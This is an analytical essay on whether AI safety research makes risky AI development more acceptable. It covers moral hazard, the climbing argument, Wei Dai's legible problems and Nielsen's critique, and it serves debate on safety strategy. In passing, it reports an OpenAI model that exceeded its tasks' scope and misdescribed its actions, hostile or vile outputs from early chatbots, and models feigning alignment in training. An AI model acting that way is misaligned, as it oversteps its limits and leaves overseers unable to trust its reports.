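# Does AI safety research make risky AI development more acceptable?

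## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI safety research is work intended to reduce harm from AI systems. Some critics, including people who work on safety themselves, argue that it can backfire by making risky AI systems easier to build, sell and permit. Suppose a company has a model that can operate a computer for its users, but keeps it from most customers because it often does things they never asked for. Its researchers then find a training method that removes most of the bad behaviour. The company releases the model six months early to millions of people, who give it bigger jobs than they would have given the old version. The model is now less likely to misbehave on any given job, but whether it does less harm overall depends on how many more jobs it does and how much damage a bad one can do.

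OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 roughly followed this pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI presented the better behaviour as a reason to use the model more, saying that users could delegate tasks with greater confidence, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Weeks later OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model had exceeded the scope of its tasks and sometimes misdescribed what it had done. Together, the two decisions suggest that a model's release depends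 on its good behaviour, which is the critics' premise. They are not evidence that total risk went up, and a defender of safety research can cite the shelved model as evidence that this condition works.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more or much more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. The critics mostly share the experts' fears about AI, but they doubt that safer models lead to less danger once everyone has adjusted to them.

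### Moral hazard and its relatives

People often call this worry moral hazard, a term from insurance. The owner of an uninsured warehouse has a strong reason to install sprinklers. Once the warehouse is insured against fire, the owner may skip the sprinklers and stack the goods closer together, because the insurer will bear most of the loss.

Risk compensation, unlike moral hazard, means taking more risk because a protection has made each risky act less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, even though no one else has taken on the driver's risk of injury. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out much of the benefit of new car-safety features in this way. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, separate the two ideas by who makes the decisions. In the insurance case, one party shields another. A person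 who uses a condom and then takes more sexual risks has made both choices, so they think "risk compensation" is the better term for that case.

The offset is the share of a safety gain that is lost to extra risk-taking. Suppose a safeguard cuts serious accidents from ten per million uses to five. If people still use the system a million times, there are five accidents and the offset is zero. At 1.5 million uses there are 7.5 accidents, so the offset is 50%. At two million there are ten, as many as before the safeguard, and the offset is 100%. At three million there are 15, so the safeguard has made things worse and the offset is 200%. If Astra's test scores carried over to ordinary use, which is a large assumption, people would have to give it roughly five and a half times as many tasks as its predecessor to get as many misaligned outcomes. Fewer would be enough if the tasks were also more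 dangerous.

The insurance idea partly fits AI, because developers collect the revenue from a release while many of the possible harms fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people who suffer when someone uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent, and concludes that companies may have too little incentive to invest in prevention. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) apply the same point to catastrophes in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They suggest that a developer might capture much of the value of its systems without bearing an equal share of the damage, though they did not try to measure how far that is true.

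The comparison with insurance doesn't fully fit, because the public isn't acting as an insurer. An insurer agrees to carry a risk, charges for it, and can refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. The public never agreed to carry the risk of AI and collects no premium for it. A real insurer could not easily take on that risk either. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* quotes a warning from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that losses from cyberattacks could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. Safety research also doesn't shift losses from developers to outsiders, because outsiders were already exposed and the research only changes how likely the harm is. The closest description is therefore risk compensation by a party that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes. A driver who follows too closely has a reason to be careful because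 he could be hurt himself, and a developer has a similar reason, but not a strong enough one.

Climate policy has an older version of this worry. Solar geoengineering is a proposed way to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. It would mask warming but leave the excess carbon dioxide in the air, and opponents fear that governments expecting a cheap way to cool the planet will do less to cut emissions. This weakening of emissions cuts by the prospect of another remedy is called mitigation deterrence, and it could happen even if no one ever attempts the cooling. Experiments have since tested the idea, with mixed results.

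### Alignment, safety frameworks and safety teams

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Those aims can conflict. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and an outside tester found that this early version would try to satisfy any request, however vile. It once proposed assassinating leading AI figures, whom it named. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse. Both rounds used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Other methods are meant for work that people can't easily check. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one called debate, in which one AI system defends an answer against challenges from another, and a human who could not have assessed the answer alone decides who won.

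A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. Стандарт reported that the company delayed the launch to strengthen its security and monitoring, and then released a version that refuses the more advanced hacking tasks. Frameworks began as voluntary public commitments that companies were not legally required to keep, and a company can rewrite its own framework. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

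A developer's safety team works to find and reduce the risks of the company's own models. It devises alignment methods, runs evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and advises on whether a model is fit to release. Some teams work on problems that are years off. OpenAI's "superalignment" team, since disbanded, worked on the safety of systems far more capable than the company's current products. Research from safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets the label "safety" by default, whatever it achieves, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of how well safety benchmarks measure safety. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains, or superficial measures, as progress on safety.

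Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count much more than this as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The claim is less convincing for that work. An audit that exposes a biased hiring tool gives its owner a reason to withdraw it, and it's hard to see how the audit alone would speed up the next release.

### Four routes from safer models to greater risk

Critics tend to treat several mechanisms as one. The mechanisms depend on different people doing different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

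**Developers push further.** This version of the claim depends on how the executives who decide what to train and release react. Guest and colleagues call the result the "dangerous valley". As an invented example, suppose a release would be worth 10 to the developer and 10 to everyone else, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the developer and 900 for everyone else. The developer expects to gain from releasing if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society as a whole expects to gain only if it is below 2%. At a 15% chance, the developer holds the model back and nobody is hurt. If alignment research lowers the chance to 5%, the developer releases the model, and society takes on an expected loss of 50 for a benefit of 20. If the research had lowered the chance to 1%, the release would have been good for everyone. Better information wouldn't fix the problem, because nobody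 in the example is careless or deceived about the risk.

**Officials permit more.** This route requires regulators or legislators to allow something they would otherwise have stopped, or to accept a company's promises in place of binding regulation (legal duties with penalties or orders behind them). In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the cryptographer Wei Dai argues that policymakers and company leaders are unlikely to allow deployment while a problem they can understand looks unsolved. Solving that problem removes their reason for refusing, even if problems they can't see remain. Research could also help a company get its product to market without officials changing their minds. Guest and colleagues note that several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require explanations for some automated decisions, and progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal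 workings, could help a company meet such a rule. That would be a bad outcome if the explanations only seemed accurate, but a fair one if they were.

**The public relaxes.** Voters and customers must come to feel safer than they are and stop pressing for restraint. The best-known possible example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was erratic and sometimes hostile when it was released in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing methods such as RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned, but that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The episode spread awareness without causing much harm, they argue, whereas a polished chatbot might have reassured people about future systems on which the same methods would fail. This is a guess about what people would have believed. Public concern could still fall, since two thirds of Americans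 think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez.

**The research improves the product.** This can happen without anyone feeling safer. Customers buy a more useful model, investors put in more money, and the developer spends it on a more capable one. RLHF, for example, can make a model better at summarising text as well as more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues also cite interpretability work that inspired a way for models to handle longer inputs. They doubt that such accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. The revenue argument seems convincing to me only if safety methods account for much of what customers pay for.

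Competition can complicate the developers' route. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that no law requires new safeguards. Cautious companies then adopt them and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them and take the lead. The argument depends on safeguards being expensive, which the post concedes is perhaps its weakest premise. If a safeguard also makes the product better, reckless companies will adopt it too. Guest and colleagues add that even if nobody's caution changes, an obedient system is more useful to a government or company that wants to do harm.

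### Whether it happens, and whether it would make the research wrong

The factual question is whether safety research reduces resistance to risky development, and by how much. Answering it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe directly. Showing that a company would have held back a badly behaved model, and for how long, is much harder than showing that it released a well-behaved one. Timing also matters, because a safeguard protects people at once, while developers and regulators may take years to respond to it.

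Such an effect would not necessarily make the research morally wrong, even if it offset much of the safety benefit. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Yet hardly anyone thinks engineers should have left aeroplanes dangerous, because flying is worth a great deal and passengers choose the risk. The comparison is limited because people exposed to a powerful AI system may have had no such choice.

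If a company uses a safety method to justify a reckless release, the company is responsible for that decision, though a researcher who saw it coming may share some of the responsibility. One can also fully accept the factual claim but reject the conclusion. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief in a volume based on a 2018 Harvard workshop, accepts that geoengineering clearly crowds out emissions cuts but denies that this is an excuse not to research it. Guest and colleagues take a similar position on AI. They want alignment work to continue, and for the dangerous valley they recommend licences that a regulator can refuse.

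## The argument that safety measures postpone failure until AI is more dangerous

The four routes above all depend on somebody reacting to safer AI. A more general argument requires only that AI keeps getting more powerful as long as nothing goes badly wrong. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024; journal version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) start from the view that AI threatens human survival, and argue that on certain assumptions this is a reason to withhold safety measures. They present the argument as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

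### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen and colleagues think safeguards could make AI failures worse by postponing them. A safeguard prevents the failures of a weak system, so the first serious failure comes later, when the system can do more damage. Similarly, if you were sure that a climber would fall from a cliff, and she asked you for chalk four feet off the ground, it would be better not to give it to her. The chalk would improve her grip and get her higher, but it wouldn't stop her from falling. She would break a few bones if she fell now, and she might die if she fell later.

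They state the argument first with every step certain, and then in a looser form that allows for chance. The looser form has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
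4. **Common decency.** If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. The second and third premises are about averages, so one exception doesn't refute them. Someone who falls off a cliff may land on spikes or pillows, so one low fall may hurt more than one high fall, but high falls can still be worse on average. The argument defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though its authors think other definitions would also work.

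Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing each year, so the first failure comes after ten years on average. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance extends the average wait to 20 years, but a failure is still almost certain eventually. If the harm AI can do grows in proportion to time, the first failure will be twice as bad on average.

The argument applies only to safety measures that let AI become more powerful before it first fails. It doesn't count against halting development, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues say their conclusion could support a ban on some AI research, restrictions on hardware, or a move away from certain kinds of safety work, depending on how seriously one takes it.

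### How safe would be safe enough?

One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call optimism, rejects the premise that failure is certain. Optimists have to hold that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety work only makes disasters rarer, the wait is longer and the eventual disaster is worse.

A safety measure that postpones failure until AI is more powerful reduces expected damage only if it lowers the chance of failure by a larger factor than the damage grows. Suppose that without the measure, failure is certain and does 4 units of damage. With the measure, failure would happen later, when AI is more powerful, and do 40 units of damage. If failure is still certain, the measure increases the damage tenfold. If the measure cuts the chance of failure to 5%, the expected damage falls to 2 units, but at 20% it rises to 8. The measure is worth having only if it brings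 the chance of failure below 10%, because at exactly 10% the greater damage fully offsets the lower chance of failure.

This result doesn't require failure to be certain without the measure. If the chance of failure were otherwise 50%, the expected damage would be 2, and the measure would have to bring the chance below 5%. In both cases the damage grows tenfold, so the chance has to fall by more than a factor of ten. The premise matters because it rules out such a fall.

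The target also moves as AI becomes more dangerous. If a failure with the measure would cost 400, the chance has to be below 1%, and at 4,000 it has to be below 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safeguard depends at some point on people or devices that can fail, such as the programmer who writes the safety code, the regulator who sets the rule or the switch that cuts the power. There is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.
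- **The perfection barrier.** Very high safety requires precise control, while random use of great power is enough to do harm. The authors compare safety to darts: hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** More powerful AI could help with safety as well as add to the danger. But even if the two stay evenly matched on average, there will be periods when the danger is ahead, and the later such a period comes, the more damage it does.

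Bottlenecking is the easiest of the three to accept, but it limits each safeguard separately, and safety depends on how often they all fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that no technique can be perfectly reliable and ask what happens when developers stack several. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, no better than one safeguard alone. In the example above, independent safeguards would clear the bar easily, while safeguards that always fail together would only just reach it.

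Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. RLHF was vulnerable to five of the seven. Two other cheap techniques, replacing human feedback with AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, were each vulnerable to the same five and one more. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, was fairly cheap and vulnerable to only two, including early deception by the model. The other techniques that avoided most of these weaknesses were expensive. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be unlikely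 to choose it.

Dung and Mai call this theoretical exercise exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training. It gives some support to the pessimists, because the methods developers find easiest to use seem likely to fail together. Dung and Mai recommend more research on techniques that fail in different circumstances, and more caution in development if all the available techniques have the same weaknesses, but they don't conclude that people should withhold safety measures.

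*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds barriers that don't depend on training. Limited permissions may constrain a badly aligned system, its developer may never deploy a dangerous capability, and people may contain a serious failure before it spreads. These are good reasons to deny that extinction is inevitable. They are weaker against the certain-failure premise, which requires only 10,000 deaths, because AI will plausibly cause a disaster of that size in the next few centuries.

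### Softening the fall

The mitigation reply accepts that failure may be certain but rejects the getting-worse premise, holding that a later failure needn't be worse. Someone could put a net under the climber, for example. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind. If an AI system is going to infect Alice with a dangerous virus tomorrow, their argument gives no reason to withhold an antiviral drug, unless such measures encourage faster development of more powerful AI.

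They doubt that mitigation would do much against a very large disaster. The people and devices that limit damage are as fallible as those that prevent it. Damage can also be harder to repair than to prevent, and deaths cannot be reversed. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling it takes very fine control.

Mitigation could also make things worse by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it happens. A certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same but the average damage is 125. This problem arises only if the damage accelerates. If it grew by the same amount each year, the average damage would be the same in both cases.

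Cappelen and colleagues concede that it could be a great idea to give the climber handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk. The handles make a fall less likely, and if she does slip she can grab one on the way down. She will climb higher, but the expected harm may be lower.

I think this concession matters more than they allow, because many AI safeguards resemble handles. Monitoring can discourage an AI agent from exceeding its task and can stop one that has started to. Training that makes a model dependable on everyday jobs but does nothing about a rare, serious failure is more like chalk. The argument is therefore more persuasive against some safety measures than others, and a useful test is whether a measure still limits the damage once something has gone wrong.

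### What happens after the first failure

The remaining reply, holism, is to consider everything that follows the first failure as well as the failure itself. In one version, a more serious first failure teaches people more, as a broken ankle might teach the climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it's a mistake on every climb. They add that fallible people and organisations may be too slow to apply what they learn.

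Another version deals with disasters that will happen whatever anyone does. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right because 2,000 more people live.

The authors agree about the village but think AI is different. The later disasters may not come, since a superintelligent system might ignore humans as humans ignore ants. Losing the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And if AI seems safe, it may attract more money, which could make the final disaster happen sooner.

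They classify holism as an attack on the comparison premise. I think the village example counts against the getting-worse premise instead. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, as the comparison premise implies, but it also makes the world better.

It also exposes a weakness in the climbing analogy. A fall ends the climb, but an AI failure doesn't end AI development unless people respond by stopping or slowing down. For the system with a 10% yearly chance of failure, halving that chance doubled the average size of the first failure. But if development carries on at the same pace regardless, halving the chance also halves the total expected damage over any given period, because a failure is half as likely in every year.

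The break-even example changes in the same way. Suppose that without the measure, an early failure does 4 units of harm, and development then continues with a 50% chance of a later failure that does 40. The expected harm without the measure is 24 units. The measure is worth having if it keeps the chance of the large failure below 60%, a much easier target than 10%.

The argument therefore depends heavily on early failures changing what developers and governments do, which is far from certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to build advanced AI and finds that a limited disaster would have little effect unless it led to new rules, such as liability for the harm.

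### Surgery and aircraft

Cappelen and colleagues say their argument that safety measures can be harmful because they enable more ambitious activity doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists or locks on front doors. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't obviously make scalpels more dangerous over time, and a lock doesn't help burglars become more powerful, so they think the getting-worse and comparison premises don't easily carry over to these cases.

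The exemption holds for surgery, though not quite for this reason. Clean instruments plausibly led surgeons to attempt longer and deeper operations, so the comparison premise may well be true of surgery. Surgery is exempt because a failed operation usually harms only the patient, which limits how bad a failure can get. The authors note a similar limit for the climber, since any fall above a certain height is fatal and climbing further doesn't make it worse.

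Aircraft are a harder case. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that checklists may have contributed to larger planes, and so to worse crashes, but they reply that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They add that their argument would have more force if transport were heading towards vehicles carrying millions of people at once.

So the exemption for aircraft depends on benefits, and defenders of AI safety can appeal to benefits too. If the extra years of safe operation in the break-even example are worth 6, the measure is worth having when the chance of failure is below 25%, rather than below 10% as before. Cappelen and colleagues treat this reply as another form of holism and call it a dangerous gamble, because AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

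They have good reason to treat the cases differently, since aviation can recover from a crash and humanity could not recover from extinction. But if the difference is one of scale, the four premises don't settle the matter. We also have to estimate how large the benefits and harms of AI are likely to be, and how much each safety measure changes them. The paper leaves the case of nuclear power open for a similar reason, since the answer may depend on whether one accident can set off others.

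### Replies in print

Much of the published criticism concerns a related paper that Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein about the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Several of the replies are also relevant to the climbing argument.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper doesn't show that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point but note that countries deter one another because each can do the other serious damage. Humans may be unable to deter AI systems that are vastly more powerful than they are. The three also make clear that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only that its difficulties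 make success less likely. That is a reasonable position, but it doesn't establish the premise that failure is certain.

In a separate commentary, Dung objected that their method leaves out some ways humanity could survive, and so gives only an upper limit on the risk. They agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Uncertainty, as usually understood, differs from risk in that people can't put a probability on it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves list scepticism about such probabilities as a reply worth exploring. If the sceptics are right, nobody can justifiably be sure that failure will occur. But nobody can show that a safety measure brings the chance below 10% either, so scepticism doesn't justify the measure.

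There is also a moral objection to standing by while accidents happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed using AI accidents to win support for a ban on further development. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think this approach faces serious ethical and practical problems. The three replied that they don't support causing or allowing accidents. On their account, people typically allow an accident, in the morally relevant sense, when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

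A safety researcher who withheld a working fix for a dangerous fault would seem to fit that description. The climbing argument implies that the researcher should sometimes withhold the fix, because its common-decency premise makes expected outcomes the only test of an action. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think it would be "a bit desperate" to escape their conclusion by rejecting that premise. Rejecting it looks less desperate to anyone who thinks that people with a special responsibility to prevent a harm can't excuse themselves by predicting that a smaller disaster now will avert a larger one later.

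## The argument that solving visible problems removes the reasons to stop

The climbing argument does not explain why people would keep building more dangerous AI as long as nothing went wrong. Wei Dai gave one explanation in his November 2025 post on legible and illegible safety problems. He argued that leaders hold a system back while a problem they understand looks unsolved, so research that solves the problem also removes their reason to wait.

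### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. He admits that this is a simplification, since legibility is a matter of degree. Illegible problems don't hold leaders back from deploying AI, because leaders don't know about them or don't see why they matter. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, work on highly legible problems is worth little and may do harm, much as work on making AI more capable does.

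An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a new system has a visible problem with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company deploys without solving it, and a hidden problem with a 20% chance. Researchers have a 50% chance of finding and solving the hidden problem within ten years, but only a 20% chance within four. If the visible problem takes ten years to solve and the company waits, the risk at deployment is 10%. If extra research solves the visible problem in four years and the company deploys then, the risk is 16%, so the extra research has made a catastrophe more likely.

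The same piece of work can therefore change from helpful to harmful. Solving a hidden problem removes a danger without removing any reason to wait. Once somebody has explained the problem well enough to worry a chief executive, it becomes a reason to wait, and solving it takes that reason away. Wei Dai advises researchers to be ready to change direction when this happens. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and more urgent than working directly on either hidden or visible problems.

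Readers asked for examples, and he collected some in a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Someone whom AI has given enormous power, for instance over a future space colony, might be corrupted by it or turn out never to have been benevolent. AI systems might manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it. AI systems that cooperate unusually well could concentrate wealth and power. A short pause in development might achieve surprisingly little because AI could go wrong in so many separate ways. A developer could make its model behave far better on office tasks without making progress on any of these problems.

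Wei Dai doubts that anyone can explain all of the less visible problems to the right people in time. A discussion with a reader led him to think it may work better to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see. A leader who believed this would not treat solving the known problems as permission to go ahead. Dai's first choice would be for developers to pause or stop. His fallback plan includes making AI better at philosophical reasoning so that it could advise people on such questions, but he worries that it would be easier to make AI look good at philosophy than to make it good.

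One reader of the follow-up post objected that hidden problems may be hidden because they matter less. If a problem has been around for years and nobody has clearly explained how it would lead to catastrophe, that is some evidence that it won't. The same reader thought that some problems on Wei Dai's list were already legible and that others didn't need to be solved before building an aligned AI. This is a reasonable objection to particular items, but it doesn't rule out a serious problem that nobody has thought of yet.

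### Whether visible problems stop anyone

Several readers of the original post rejected its first premise, pointing out that companies already deploy AI with plenty of visible problems unsolved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy even if someone showed their leaders a 20% chance of catastrophe.

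This objection can reverse the conclusion. In the example above, suppose the company will deploy after four years whatever happens. The two problems together then pose a risk of about 41% if the visible one is still unsolved, compared with 16% if research has solved it, so the research makes deployment much safer. If the company's decision is uncertain, the research is harmful only if the chance that the company would have waited is above roughly 81%.

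That threshold depends a lot on how dangerous the visible problem is. If the problem has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the research is harmful whenever the chance of waiting is above about 41%. Wei Dai's argument is therefore strongest for problems that alarm leaders more than they endanger the world, such as a chatbot that insults customers, and weak for a visible problem that could itself kill millions of people.

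The premise can hold even if leaders aren't conscientious. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two ordinary reasons a company might not deploy a very powerful system. First, catastrophic failures are bad for sales, since nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Second, people don't want to die, so they won't deploy a system they expect to kill them. The commercial reason applies only to failures that customers notice and care about. The fear of death applies to more failures, but only if leaders believe in the danger.

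In the discussion under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, participants disagreed about whether such leaders exist. One had stopped believing that persuasion could work. They argued that companies can't sell a fully aligned AI, because it would refuse to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with rubbish. They also argued that a leader who became worried enough to slow down would face investors who wanted to speed up, and might lose their job or the market. Another participant replied that the heads of the big AI companies would gladly accept a way to avoid losing control of AI, since they would die too. Wei Dai was unsure who was right. Both could be, since a leader may want a solution but be unable to wait for it.

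Researchers can test the argument's claim about how leaders behave by looking for models that companies held back because of a known fault, and for models they released despite one. The claim about hidden problems is much harder to test, because a problem stops being hidden once somebody can point to it. The best available check is to list the risks that specialists described years before executives took them seriously, and see how many turned out to matter. Wei Dai says that some of the problems he has written about have become more legible over time, but the reader who objected to his list had not noticed this happening to many of them.

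### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Wei Dai worries about the problems that remain unsolved when a company deploys its AI. Michael Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026), a talk that restates a case he first made in 2025, that the world could be in great danger even if every company aligned its own systems. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote a book on neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting. He thinks AI could go out of control and cause a catastrophe, but he treats this as one example of a wider problem.

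The wider problem is that knowledge gives people power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and to nuclear weapons, and it's hard to see how anyone could have had the first without the second. Artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would greatly speed up both beneficial and harmful discoveries. Nielsen mainly fears that it would find "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He thinks this very likely, though he accepts that well-informed people have quite different intuitions.

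Alignment protects against this only if everyone's systems are aligned and stay that way. Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model of biology trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model was extremely poor at generating human viruses. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks further training on the missing data would almost certainly undo the protection. People would have respectable reasons to do that training, because gene therapy relies on viruses that can enter human cells. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an open language model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

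Those two cases involve models that anyone can download. A company can stop outsiders from retraining its model by keeping it on its own servers, but a rival or an army could still build a powerful system without the same restrictions. Nielsen's argument requires only that somebody will build one.

The argument so far shows only that alignment isn't enough. To show that alignment work can make things worse, Nielsen adds a claim about speed. He believes that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business, because methods such as RLHF make models do what customers want and more acceptable to journalists and governments. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from people on Twitter and repeated them. Nielsen thinks that fiasco encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop methods that prevent such behaviour. In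 his view, the better products then attract more use, and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". Markets supply it well when customers suffer the harm at once and can see what caused it. For example, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, or falls on other people, as air pollution does. He expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to be of the kinds that markets handle badly.

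Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches safe. Societies control fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, not with guardrails on matches. These measures cost the United States more than $300 billion in 2014. He wants a similar effort to make the world outside AI systems safer, including forms of surveillance that detect threats without giving too much power to the people who run them.

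Real safety matches light only on a prepared surface, which prevents some accidents but not arson. That supports Nielsen's view that safer matches can't replace a fire code, but it doesn't make inventing them a mistake. The comparison would count against alignment work only if safer matches had caused many more fires than they prevented. Nielsen's conclusion depends on how much alignment work speeds up AI, and on whether defences could have caught up in the time lost.

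Nielsen still thinks developers should keep AI systems from going rogue, but he considers this a secondary goal that the market will pay for anyway. In 2025 he advised people to ask whether their work strengthens AI companies or builds up the rest of society. He would prefer that most additional researchers work on governance, defensive technology or slowing AI down. But if companies will hire plenty of alignment researchers regardless, one more probably speeds up AI very little. The plentiful supply is a good reason to work on something more neglected, but it weakens the argument that one person would do much harm by staying in alignment.

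Another objection is that the first superintelligence might gain power over all its rivals, in which case aligning that one system would matter more than anything else. Nielsen accepts that alignment would be the goal in that scenario, but he still doubts that the field is short of workers.

Some of Nielsen's premises can be tested. Security researchers can measure what it costs to strip the safeguards from a model, and economists can try to estimate how much alignment methods add to sales. The evidence on RLHF, the method he uses as his main illustration, bears directly on the sales question. Nobody can safely test whether recipes for ruin exist, and the argument is much weaker if they don't.

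### Safety work as reputation

Wei Dai and Nielsen worry about safety methods that work, but ineffective research could also speed up development if it convinced outsiders that a company was careful. Remmelt Ellen (2024) makes this argument in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, as part of a case against taking safety jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

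Ellen's other reasons are more familiar. General methods can't keep up with systems that become more complex and connected every year. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas. Under commercial pressure, managers may reassign safety staff to work they never signed up for. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

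Ellen had already complained to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in IT support and product engineering. In a letter reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, Ellen warned that the companies would use alignment work to avoid stricter rules, such as a duty to document copyrighted training data. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the board could also lend the companies some of its good reputation.

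80,000 Hours removed one of the posts but kept most of the others. Benjamin Hilton, replying for the organisation, denied that safety research at the companies was harmful overall. He thought working there, even in roles outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. In his own article on the subject, he advised enormous care before joining a company that might do great harm. Ellen answered that many people would click through from the job board without reading it.

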